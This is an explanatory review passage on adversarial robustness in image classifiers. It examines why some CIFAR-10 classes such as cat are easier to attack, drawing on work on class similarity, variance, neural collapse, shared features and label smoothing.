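
A direction here is a fixed pattern that one can add to any image at varying strength. To find the important directions for a class, Jetley and colleagues used DeepFool to push images of other classes up to the boundary with that class. They measured how strongly the boundary curves in each direction at those points and averaged the results over many images. Along the most curved directions, the class's score changed a lot, and in much the same way whatever the image showed. Adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network label it a frog. Along the flattest directions, the scores hardly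 changed.

They then tested whether the network needs these directions for ordinary classification. They kept only the components of test images along a chosen set of directions and measured accuracy. In many cases, the network could make most of its decisions using a fairly small number of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions were of little use. Perturbations from three standard attacks lay mostly in the directions most useful for classification. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to a limited set of directions, it found small perturbations only if the set included directions the network used to classify.

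If this is right, deleting the vulnerable directions should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, by shrinking each image from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging it again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy on clean images fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and the share of images fooled by perturbations made for the original network fell from 100% to 41.7%. Making the same perturbations ten times as large, still under 2% of the image's magnitude, raised that share to 88.3%. An attack designed for the modified network could succeed with smaller perturbations than these.

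Many of the features that distinguish a horse from a truck, such as legs and fur, don't help distinguish it from a camel. The network has to rely on the remaining differences, and an attacker who wants a camel only has to alter those. This explanation extrapolates from the experiments of Jetley and colleagues, who compared each class with all the others together and didn't examine individual pairs. Their results also describe only the features that ordinary networks had learned, so they don't show whether other training could produce features that are as useful but harder to alter. Jetley and colleagues see such features as the only real solution.

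### Are the prototypes of similar classes really closer together?

The horse and camel example gave similar classes similar prototypes, with a cosine of 0.8 between horse and camel and 0 between horse and truck. Trained networks often don't have this difference. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the features of all images in a class gather around a single point, and all pairs of prototypes tend towards the same angle. As *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines it, a fully collapsed network picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's features.

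With ten classes, full collapse would give every pair of prototypes a cosine of −1/9. The ideal horse would then be 0.745 from every boundary, and camel would be no easier to reach than truck. Robust networks seem to come fairly close to this equal spacing. When prototypes are equally spaced, the denominator in the distance formula is the same for every pair of classes, so the margin alone ranks images by their distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the margin with this distance in 26 adversarially trained models, and the choice had very little effect on their results.

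Similarity can still matter if it affects where individual images lie. Suppose the three prototypes are equally spaced, all at right angles to one another, and a horse image scores 0.9 for horse, 0.4 for camel and 0 for truck. By the distance formula, the image is 0.35 from the camel boundary and 0.64 from the truck boundary, because it scores higher for camel than for truck.

Some evidence suggests that features keep this kind of information. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the classes merged in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. The features of images from the same original class stayed closer together, although the labels gave the network no reason to separate them. Full collapse would have made the features of airplanes and dogs indistinguishable. Hou and colleagues also plotted the features of 1,000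 CIFAR-10 images on a two-dimensional map, where cats and dogs were neighbours. This is weaker evidence, because such maps distort distances. The distance and gradient formulas hold whether or not features keep this information, and only the source of the small margin changes.

### Do distances between features carry over to pixels?

The attacker changes pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features can amplify some changes and reduce others. In the original example, the truck boundary is 2.2 times as far away in feature space as the camel boundary. If the network were three times as sensitive to pixel changes that lead towards truck as to those that lead towards camel, truck would be the easier target.

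A limit on the network's overall sensitivity guarantees that distant classes are hard to reach, but not that close ones are easy to reach. If a pixel change of size $r$ can move the features by at most $Lr$, a property known as Lipschitz continuity, then the pixel change needed to reach a boundary is at least the feature distance divided by $L$.

Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used the FAB attack, with no limit on size, to estimate how large a pixel change would move each test image across the nearest boundary. To check whether images with smaller margins also needed smaller changes, they compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In 30 of the 32 models, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, but in the other two it was only 0.28 and 0.43. At a $\tau$ of 0.75,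 choosing the image with the smaller margin correctly identifies which of two images is easier to attack about 87% of the time.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that most robust models roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to a boundary. In a model where margin and pixel distance were strongly correlated, differences between classes in pixel distance also appeared in the margins. Where the correlation was weak, its strength varied considerably from class to class. These results support using margins to explain why some images and classes are easier to attack than others. They don't directly test whether a horse is easier to turn into a camel than into a truck, which is a comparison between targets for the same image.

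In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) came closer to that by recording which wrong classes surround an image in pixel space. They tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that crossed a boundary, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions.

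Adversarial training made the surrounding classes more varied for eight of the ten classes, as measured by entropy, which is higher when the wrong classes are more evenly mixed. Entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 for cat and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer. Paiton and colleagues conclude that an image's neighbours reflect similarity in meaning less closely in a robust network than in an ordinary one.

This complicates the argument but doesn't overturn it, because how easy an image is to attack depends on the nearest boundary, and the search is designed to move away from that boundary to find new directions. In a robust network, the nearest boundary to a cat image can be with dog even if the next few dozen lead to frog, bird and ship. Cat and deer, the two weakest classes in Xu and colleagues' measurements, have the most varied neighbours in the adversarially trained network. With ten images per class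 this could be chance, but it agrees with Medi and colleagues' explanation that cat is weak because its region borders almost every other class.

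## Is similarity the only cause?

Similarity can't be the only cause of the imbalance, because cat is as similar to dog as dog is to cat, yet cat is usually more vulnerable. Classes also differ in how much their images vary and how many other classes lie close by, and either difference could explain such a gap. Adversarial training then widens the gap, especially with a large training radius (the perturbation limit during training).

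### Cat and dog, automobile and truck

In some networks, cat and dog have almost equal accuracy until the attack gets strong. Tian and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial examples made for a different network, which is a weak attack. In three of the four, cat's accuracy was within about 2 points of dog's. Under PGD, a stronger attack, cat was 8 to 15 points behind in those three. In the fourth, cat was already 16 points behind under the weak attack and 24 points behind under the strongest attack they tried. So a network may recognise cats nearly as well as dogs, but with more of the cats it recognises lying close to a boundary.

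Whether cat or dog is weaker also depends on the network. Shah and colleagues found dog to be the weakest class in four models. In one of them, dog scores 0.024 and cat 0.038, a relative difference about as large as any in the 13 models where cat is weaker. Shah and colleagues attribute the usual pattern to the images rather than to training, but these reversals suggest that training has some influence too.

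Automobile is puzzling for the opposite reason, because it is the strongest class even though it resembles truck. Tian and colleagues found that deleting one of the two classes and retraining corrected many of the errors on the other, much as it did for cat and dog. Having a lookalike therefore doesn't always make a class weak. How close the lookalike is and how widely the images are spread also matter.

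### Variation within a class

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to one class varying more than another. If cat photographs vary more than dog photographs, more of them are far from a typical cat, and some of those are near the boundary with dog. Their two-dimensional example shows that adversarial training puts the more varied class at a further disadvantage.

Two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution. One is centred at (2, 2) with a variance of 2 in each direction, and the other is centred at (−2, −2) with a variance of 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The best straight boundary uses only an image's position along the line through the two centres, so the problem reduces to two bell curves. Their centres are 5.66 apart, and their standard deviations are 1.41 for the spread-out class and 1 for the compact class.

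Without an attack, the best boundary is where the two curves have the same height, because anywhere else a small shift would fix more errors in one class than it caused in the other. This boundary is 3.23 from the centre of the spread-out class and 2.43 from the centre of the compact one, because examples in the spread-out class tend to lie farther from their centre.

An attacker who changes both coordinates by 0.5 moves an image 0.71 towards the boundary. For training, this has the same effect as moving each centre 0.71 inwards, which leaves the centres 4.24 apart. The spread-out class's extra room shrinks with this distance, so the boundary moves back towards the midpoint, 0.15 closer to the spread-out class. The table gives the resulting error rates.

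| | Spread-out class | Compact class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary boundary | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean error, robust boundary | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Error under attack, ordinary boundary | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Error under attack, robust boundary | 4.7% | 3.1% |

Xu and colleagues prove that clean error changes in the same directions for any number of dimensions, provided the variances differ and the attack is too weak to move the two centres past each other. If the variances are equal, the boundary stays at the midpoint and both classes have the same error.

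With the ordinary boundary, the compact class is slightly weaker under attack, because a push of 0.71 is larger relative to that class's standard deviation. Moving the boundary lowers the average error under attack by only about 0.1 points but creates a gap of 1.6 points between the classes. Adversarial training minimises the average, so it moves the boundary even for a tiny gain.

The example doesn't match CIFAR-10 in one respect. It predicts that adversarial training lowers the clean error of the easier class, but Xu and colleagues measured a rise in clean error for all ten classes, even for automobile. Variance can explain why the error rose more for some classes than for others, but the rise across all classes must have another cause.

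### Distance to the other classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead emphasize distance in *DAFA*, which also introduces a training method. They keep the two normal distributions of Xu and colleagues but let the distance between them vary. The harder class has standard deviation $\sigma > 1$ and a centre whose $d$ coordinates all equal $\eta$. The easier class has standard deviation 1 and a centre whose coordinates all equal $-\alpha\eta$, so a larger $\alpha$ moves the classes farther apart.

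Their first theorem says that the harder class's error falls as the classes move apart, both with and without an attack. Their second says that the gap between the two classes shrinks as well. With the best robust boundary, the harder class's error under attack is

$$R_{+1} = \Phi\left(-A\,g + \sqrt{\frac{A^2 g^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}}\right), \qquad A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sigma^2-1}, \qquad g = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\eta - \varepsilon$$

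Here $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, and $g$ is half the distance between the centres along each coordinate, minus the amount the attacker can remove. The table shows the results of applying the formula, and its counterpart for the easier class, to the variances of the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Centres | Robust error, spread-out class | Robust error, compact class | Gap in points |
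|---|---|---|---|
| ±(1.5, 1.5) | 14.65% | 8.99% | 5.66 |
| ±(2, 2) | 4.68% | 3.06% | 1.62 |
| ±(3, 3) | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.06 |

The gap grows quickly as the classes get closer, but it comes from the difference in their variances. If both classes had a variance of 1, each would have an error of 7.9% in the top row, and the gap would be zero in every row. So within a single pair, distance only determines how large a gap a given difference in variance produces.

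The attack appears in the formula only through $g$, where it has the same effect as moving the classes closer together. Lee and colleagues also show that switching from ordinary to robust training widens the gap more for close classes than for distant ones, provided the classes start out well separated. In the example, the gap rises from 0.37 to 1.62 points with centres at ±(2, 2), and from 1.62 to 5.66 points with closer centres at ±(1.5, 1.5).

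With three or more classes, distance can create a gap even when all the variances are equal. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three identical bell curves in a row, where the middle class is the hardest. Suppose each boundary is 1.5 standard deviations from the centres on either side, and the attacker can move an image by 1 standard deviation. The two outer classes then have a robust error of 30.9%. The middle class is the same distance from each neighbour as that neighbour is from it, but its robust error is 61.7% because it can lose images on both sides.

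Cat may be weaker than dog because it has more close neighbours, which would explain the difference without variance. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, most misclassified cats were assigned to classes other than dog, which fits this explanation. But Medi and colleagues suggest that cat has so many neighbours because its photographs vary so much. If so, the explanation still depends on variance.

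### Does distance predict robustness better than variance?

Lee and colleagues tested their account by changing the other classes in the cat classifier's training set. They used TRADES to train one network on cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and another on cats, airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. Both networks used the same cat images. Under a strong attack, cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second.

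This is the most direct evidence that distance matters, because the photographs of cats varied just as much in both experiments. But part of the change in rank comes from the other classes, since the four vehicle classes resemble one another and cat resembles none of them. The network also learns different features for each task, so the spread of the cats in its feature space may have changed even though the images did not.

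In a second test, Lee and colleagues trained networks to separate birds from one other class. They chose bird because it was the less accurate class in most pairs. Its partners were deer, horse and truck, from nearest to farthest. When they paired these three with one another, the classes had nearly the same accuracy, which suggests they are about equally difficult. As the partner became more distant, bird's accuracy rose and the gap within the pair shrank. This held for ordinary networks on clean images and for robust networks under PGD at 8/255.

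Both trends agree with the theorems, though three pairs is a very small sample. The gap within a pair also implies that bird differs from its partners in something besides distance, since distance is the same for both classes. In the theoretical model, this other difference is variance.

The third test compared all ten CIFAR-10 classes in TRADES-trained networks. Lee and colleagues defined each class's centre as the average of its images' features just before the network's last layer. They measured a class's distance as the average straight-line distance from its centre to the other nine centres, and its variance as the average squared distance of its images from their own centre. Classes with a larger distance had higher robust accuracy, while variance showed no apparent correlation with accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that distance matters more than variance in how hard a class is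 to classify under attack.

Ten classes are too few to rule out variance. With ten points, an observed correlation of zero would still be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The classes also aren't independent, because six are animals and four are vehicles. Almost any quantity that differs between the two groups will correlate with robust accuracy.

The variance measure may also hide the effect of variance, because it adds up spread in every direction, while only spread towards a boundary makes images vulnerable. The distances also come from the same network whose accuracy they are supposed to explain. If the network gives many cats dog-like features, the centre of the cat class moves towards the centre of the dog class, so a short distance can be a result of poor accuracy as well as a cause. The comparison of animals with vehicles is the most convincing of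 the three tests, because it changes a class's neighbours instead of only observing them.

### The training radius

A larger training radius generally makes a network more robust on average, but Ma, Wang and Liu found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that it also widens the gap between classes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at four radii and attacked them all at 16/255, a larger limit than usual. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 under a single-step attack.

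| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 |

Training against a stronger attack raised the average by 12.4 points but made the weakest class easier to attack. Cat and deer lost about 4 points each, while ship gained 28.2. The standard deviation across the ten classes rose from about 11 to 20 points.

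The results under PGD are harder to interpret. For the same network, average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 23.9%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from about 2.6 to 12.4 points. When the average was only 3.3%, most classes must have had accuracies close to zero, so they couldn't differ much. The standard deviation fell relative to the average. The decline in cat's accuracy under the single-step attack is better evidence that a large radius can harm a weak class, because accuracies near zero can't explain it.

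Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that, for two normal distributions and a straight boundary, the variance between the classes' robust accuracies always grows with the training radius if one class is more spread out than the other. As stated, this seems too strong. In Xu and colleagues' example, the compact class is slightly less accurate under attack when the training radius is 0, and the spread-out class is less accurate when the radius is 0.5. The gap must therefore disappear somewhere in between, and the calculated radius is about 0.12. Beyond that radius, the gap grows, as Ma and colleagues claim.

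Another of their theorems is that adversarial training widens the gap in robust accuracy compared with ordinary training, even when the variances are equal. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, report that the proof is faulty because a step between two equations is unexplained and one inequality is false when the training and test limits are small. Even with a sound proof, the theorem wouldn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because two classes with equal variances have equal errors unless one is more common than the other, and every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of images. These problems don't affect the measurements.

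### Why does every class lose clean accuracy?

Hu and colleagues explain the loss of clean accuracy that the variance example leaves out. They study two classes with normal distributions of the same spread and shape, again with a straight boundary. If the classes are equally common, robust training makes the classifier rely on different measurements, which generally lowers clean accuracy by the same amount on both.

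In one of their examples, each image has 4 strong measurements, whose averages are 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 48 weak ones, whose averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Every measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The weak measurements are useful in combination, and an ordinary classifier that uses all 52 has an error of

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{4\times 1^2 + 48\times 0.5^2}\right) = \Phi(-4) \approx 0.003\%$$

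An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.75 can reverse the average of every weak measurement but not of the strong ones, so the best robust classifier ignores the weak ones. Its clean error is $\Phi(-\sqrt{4}) = \Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, on both classes.

Extending this example suggests why similar pairs might lose more clean accuracy. Suppose another pair of classes differs in only 1 strong measurement and 60 weak ones. An ordinary classifier separates this pair just as well, with an error of 0.003%, but the robust classifier's clean error is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. If cats differ from dogs mainly in fine details, while automobiles differ from most other classes in overall shape, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy more for cats. Xu and colleagues found that it added 23.5 percentage points of clean error for cats and 4.3 for automobiles.

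Robust training doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues show that the best robust and ordinary classifiers have the same clean accuracy if the classes are equally common and differ by the same amount in every measurement. In Xu and colleagues' example, the classes also differ equally in both coordinates, so robust training keeps both and changes only the position of the boundary.

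Hu and colleagues also find that unequal class sizes widen the gap in clean accuracy. In their example with 52 measurements, if one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the rare class's clean error rises from 0.009% under ordinary training to 50% under robust training. The common class's error stays close to zero. This can't affect CIFAR-10, because its classes are equal in size, but it may contribute to the gap on SVHN, where class sizes differ. But when extreme values are much more frequent than in a normal distribution, robust training can leave the gap unchanged or even reduce it.

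They then compared ordinary and adversarial training on real images. With equal class sizes, adversarial training hardly changed the gap in clean accuracy between two classes of MNIST digits. It did change the gap between CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, which they attribute to cats being harder to learn. When one class had 5 or 10 times as many images as the other, adversarial training added almost nothing to the gap on CIFAR-10, because even the ordinary network got nearly all images of the rare class wrong.

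### How much of the gap does each cause explain?

None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to the gap, but the error rates of Xu and colleagues show at which stage the gap arises and how much of it lies between cat and its closest lookalike. The table gives the differences in error rate, in percentage points.

| | Cat minus automobile | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 9.5 | 1.3 |
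| Added by adversarial training, clean images | 19.2 | 6.6 |
| Added by the attack | 19.7 | 8.4 |
| Total | 48.4 | 16.3 |

The difference between cat and dog is about a third of the difference between cat and automobile. Cats resemble dogs as much as dogs resemble cats, so that resemblance can't explain this third by itself. Cat's similarity to other classes, greater variation among cat images, or the position of the boundary must contribute. The remaining 32.1 points are the difference between dog and automobile. Similarity could explain all of them, but dogs may also vary more than automobiles.

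Variance and distance are compatible explanations, since vulnerability depends on their ratio. Doubling the spread of every class has the same effect on clean errors as halving all the distances. Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree only about which of the two differs more between real classes. Distance currently has better experimental support, because changing the cat class's neighbours moved cat from last place to first.

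Tian and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of variance when they gave the cats in the test images a white background. This removed one source of variation and made the cat class more robust, but it also changed which classes the cats resembled, so either change could explain the improvement.

The training radius mostly magnifies existing differences. At the smallest radius that Ma and colleagues tested, ship was already 22.2 points ahead of cat, and raising the radius to 16/255 widened the gap by another 32.4 points. The loss of weak measurements can also magnify a difference between pairs of classes, but in the balanced model of Hu and colleagues it affects both members of a pair equally, so it could help explain why cats and dogs are both weaker than automobiles, but not why cats are weaker than dogs.

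## Can a classifier be trained to ignore a real similarity?

A classifier can be trained to ignore a real similarity to some extent, but this doesn't seem to help. The features that horses and camels share are also evidence that an image doesn't show a truck. A classifier that ignores them gets worse at ruling out trucks and no better at ruling out camels. Training can also place all classes equally far apart inside a network, but the equal spacing breaks down on new images and doesn't stop attacks.

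### What a shared feature is good for

Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of horses, camels and trucks, and legs are visible in 90% of the horse photographs, 90% of the camel photographs and 1% of the truck photographs. A photograph with visible legs is then 90 times as likely to show a horse as a truck, but equally likely to show a horse or a camel. A classifier that ignores legs therefore loses strong evidence for ruling out trucks, without getting any better at telling horses from camels.

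The same thing happens in a network's last layer. The margin of horse over camel is

$$f_{\text{horse}} - f_{\text{camel}} = \sum_j g(x)_j\,\big(W[\text{horse},j] - W[\text{camel},j]\big)$$

A feature with the same weight for both classes drops out of this sum, so a classifier can rely on legs and still ignore them when it chooses between horse and camel. Removing the leg feature wouldn't add any features that tell the two animals apart.

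Wei and colleagues make this precise with a model of three classes, which we can call A, B and C. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes has one shared feature. In images of a class that has the feature, its value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In all other images its value is 0. Class-specific features get weight $w_1$ and shared features get weight $w_2$, so the score of A is

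$$f_A = w_1 x_A + w_2\,(x_{AB} + x_{AC})$$

and the other two scores follow the same pattern. The margins of A over its rivals are then

$$f_A - f_B = w_1(x_A - x_B) + w_2(x_{AC} - x_{BC})$$

$$f_A - f_C = w_1(x_A - x_C) + w_2(x_{AB} - x_{BC})$$

The feature that A shares with B is missing from the margin over B, but it counts in A's favour against C.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. On an image of A, the best attack lowers the three features that A has and raises the three that it lacks. The average of each bracket falls from $\mu$ to $\mu - 2\varepsilon$, and the chance that A still outscores B is

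$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this chance is 84% if the classifier uses only class-specific features ($w_2 = 0$) and 92% if it gives both kinds equal weight. Wei and colleagues prove that the chance rises steadily as $w_2$ grows from 0 to $w_1$. It rises because two noisy measurements are more reliable than one.

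The proof compares only two classes at a time, but an image is classified correctly only if its true class outscores both rivals. In the example, shared features raise the chance of this only from 84% to 87%. Without shared features, both margins depend on the same value of $x_A$, so a true class that outscores one rival also outscores the other. With them, the margins vary partly independently, so the true class can outscore one rival but not the other. In this model, a strong enough attack makes this added risk outweigh the benefit, and shared features then reduce robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, giving them equal weight lowers the chance of outscoring both rivals from 58% to 45%.

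We can also use the model to see what happens if a classifier ignores a single similarity. If we again use $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and equal weights, but delete only the feature that A and B share, A still beats B 92% of the time. But A now beats C only 69% of the time instead of 92%, while C beats A slightly more often (96%). Adding a constant to the scores of A and B can equalize the 69% and 96% rates, but only at about 89% each. Ignoring the similarity between A and B therefore doesn't make them easier to tell apart, and it makes both harder to separate from C.

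### Shared features come and go during training

Wei and colleagues also measured how much real networks use shared features. They start from the table $C[i,j]$, which compares the contributions that features make to the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ on attacked test images. They then add up all the positive entries for pairs of different classes:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C[i,j],\,0)$$

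CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes there are 90 entries to add, so the score could in principle reach 90.

A PreAct ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) using ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, although its robust accuracy on training images kept improving. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting. The table gives the CAS score and robust accuracy at three points in training, and includes runs with a larger training radius.

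| Point in training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best epoch | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At every training radius, the network used shared features most when it was most robust. At 8/255, the average entry was about 0.28 at the best epoch and 0.10 at the last. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the use of shared features hardly changed between those epochs. The decline after the best epoch also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with attacks limited by $\ell_2$ distance, and in a vision transformer, a different type of network.

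The most extreme case came from a form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks to save computation. With this method, robust accuracy sometimes drops quickly to almost zero. When this happened, the CAS score fell to 2.1.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a network first learns shared and class-specific features together, because both reduce the loss while it is high. Later, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on shared features, because they also raise the scores of wrong classes. It then loses evidence that it would need to classify new images.

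The figures fit this account but don't establish it. The score doesn't track robustness over the whole run. At 8/255, the network scored much lower at the last epoch than at epoch 10 (9.0 against 16.7) but was more robust (42.5% against 36.9%). The network also memorises its training images late in training, which could reduce both robustness and the use of shared features. Separating these explanations would require suppressing shared features while keeping everything else the same. Wei and colleagues also report only average robust accuracy, so it's unknown whether cats and other weak classes benefit most from shared features, or benefit at all.

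### Why labels discourage shared features

A standard label is "one-hot", meaning that it assigns 1 to the true class and 0 to all others. For a photograph of an automobile, the cross-entropy loss is therefore lowest when the network gives "truck" a probability of exactly 0. But wheels raise the truck score as well as the automobile score. The pressure on the truck score is proportional to

$$p_{\text{truck}} - q_{\text{truck}}$$

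where $p$ is the network's probability and $q$ is the label's value. With a one-hot label, $q_{\text{truck}} = 0$, so the pressure to lower the truck score never quite disappears. An attack makes it stronger by raising $p_{\text{truck}}$.

In the three-class model, Wei and colleagues calculate when this pressure eliminates shared features altogether. Their training loss is the average amount by which the best rival outscores the true class under attack, plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ that keeps the weights small. The best weights are

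$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}$$

with $w_2$ set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number. The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ appears because each shared feature of A also helps a rival: $x_{AB}$ raises the score of B, and $x_{AC}$ raises the score of C. The attacker benefits from whichever happens to be larger, and the larger of the two is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ above the mean.

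Another theorem of Wei and colleagues implies that, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, training drops shared features once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.36 but keeps class-specific features up to 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, shared features get 44% of the weight of class-specific ones. The theorem agrees with the lower peak scores at larger training radii in the table.

It doesn't explain why losing shared features should harm a network, though. In the model, 0.36 is also the point beyond which a small weight on shared features lowers the chance of beating both rivals, so training drops them just when they stop being useful. The model doesn't train on a limited set of images that it could memorise, so it can't reproduce robust overfitting.

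Soft labels reduce the pressure on a network to ignore features that similar classes share. If the label for an automobile gives "truck" a value of 0.08, training stops pushing the network's probability for truck down once it reaches 0.08, so the network can keep using wheels as evidence. The simplest version, label smoothing, gives every wrong class the same small value. Knowledge distillation instead trains the network partly to match the probabilities of another network, the teacher. A good teacher gives "truck" a higher probability than "frog" for a picture of an automobile, so its labels contain information about which classes are similar.

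According to the third theorem, smoothing lets shared features survive stronger attacks. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, training drops them at $\varepsilon = 0.41$ instead of 0.36. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, their weight rises from 44% to 62% of the weight of class-specific features, although the chance that the correct class outscores both others stays at about 87%. This result nearly follows from the model's assumptions, because the smoothed loss directly rewards higher scores for the wrong classes, and shared features are the main way to raise those scores. The model also treats every pair of classes as equally similar, so it can't be used to distinguish smoothing from distillation.

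Labels that reflect a similarity between classes seem to produce more robust networks, on average, than labels that ignore it. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which soft labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. When they used distillation themselves, the CAS score changed little between the best and last epochs. But a teacher's labels may also help in other ways, such as by making training images harder to memorise.

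### Do fully trained networks erase similarity?

Neural collapse, however, seems to show that a network can treat all classes as equally different. In this pattern, described earlier, long training gathers each class's features around a single point and spaces the prototypes at equal angles. The class averages, measured from their common centre, line up with the prototypes. After full collapse on CIFAR-10, cat would be about 96 degrees from both dog and truck. One-hot labels encourage this equal spacing because they contain no information about which classes are alike. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* also reports that networks became more robust as collapse progressed.

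Collapse isn't guaranteed even on training images. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that equal spacing is optimal for cross-entropy when all classes are the same size, but that ordinary training can get close to zero loss without reaching that spacing. Training can instead reduce the penalty on large weights by shrinking the last layer's weights and enlarging the features to match, which leaves all scores unchanged.

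The bigger problem is that the collapse doesn't carry over to new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several types of network on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, and measured the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images but never did on test images.

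Hui and colleagues also argue that full collapse on test images is unrealistic, because it would place every new image at the average of its correct class. Even a network trained on ten images would then contain all the information needed for the best possible classification. The 2022 review *Neural Collapse* likewise concludes that collapse on test data depends on the data.

Hui and colleagues measured the spread within classes but not the angles between them. However, an attack on a particular image depends on the spread, since an image can lie close to one boundary even when the class averages are equally spaced.

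Some information about similarity also remains on the training images. In the experiment with merged CIFAR-10 labels from *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, automatic grouping recovered all ten original classes from the small remaining variation. But collapse seems to remove some useful information. Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish only animals from objects, then retrained them to distinguish eight of the original classes. The more collapsed a network was before retraining, the lower its final accuracy.

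### Does equal spacing survive an attack?

In ordinary networks, wide separation between class averages doesn't prevent attacks. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* reports that attacks at 8/255 on the training images of fully collapsed networks reduced accuracy to 0% and moved images from near their own class average to near a wrong one. When the attacked images were grouped by predicted class, their averages deviated only slightly in angle from the original class averages. Targeted attacks meant to turn every class into the next one on the list all succeeded too. They worked even though the class averages were 96 degrees apart, because the layers before the last one can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features.

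The untargeted attacks also didn't spread the images evenly over the wrong classes. The spread should have been roughly even if equal spacing in feature space had made all targets equally easy. The study didn't check whether the classes that received the most images were the similar ones.

Networks adversarially trained for 400 epochs placed both clean and attacked training images in the same equally spaced arrangement and classified all of them correctly. But on attacked test images the arrangement disappeared, and robust accuracy was below 40%. These networks had been trained well past the point where robust overfitting begins.

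TRADES did not produce equal spacing, even on training images, although it also drove its loss close to zero. So a network can be robust without equal spacing, and one with equal spacing on its training images can still misclassify most attacked test images.

### Forcing the classes apart

Some methods impose the spacing from the start. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix one centre $\mu^*_y$ for each class before training. All centres have the same length, and their positions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. The network then learns to place each image's features $z$ near the centre of its class:

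$$L(z, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - \mu^*_y\|^2$$

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the new loss was 92.7%, almost the same as with cross-entropy (92.9%). Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, adapted to the new loss, accuracy was 24.8% instead of 3.6%. Pang and colleagues also tried placing the centres at random, which gave 18.4% under attack. So most of the apparent gain came from gathering each class around a fixed point, and less than a third came from spacing the points equally.

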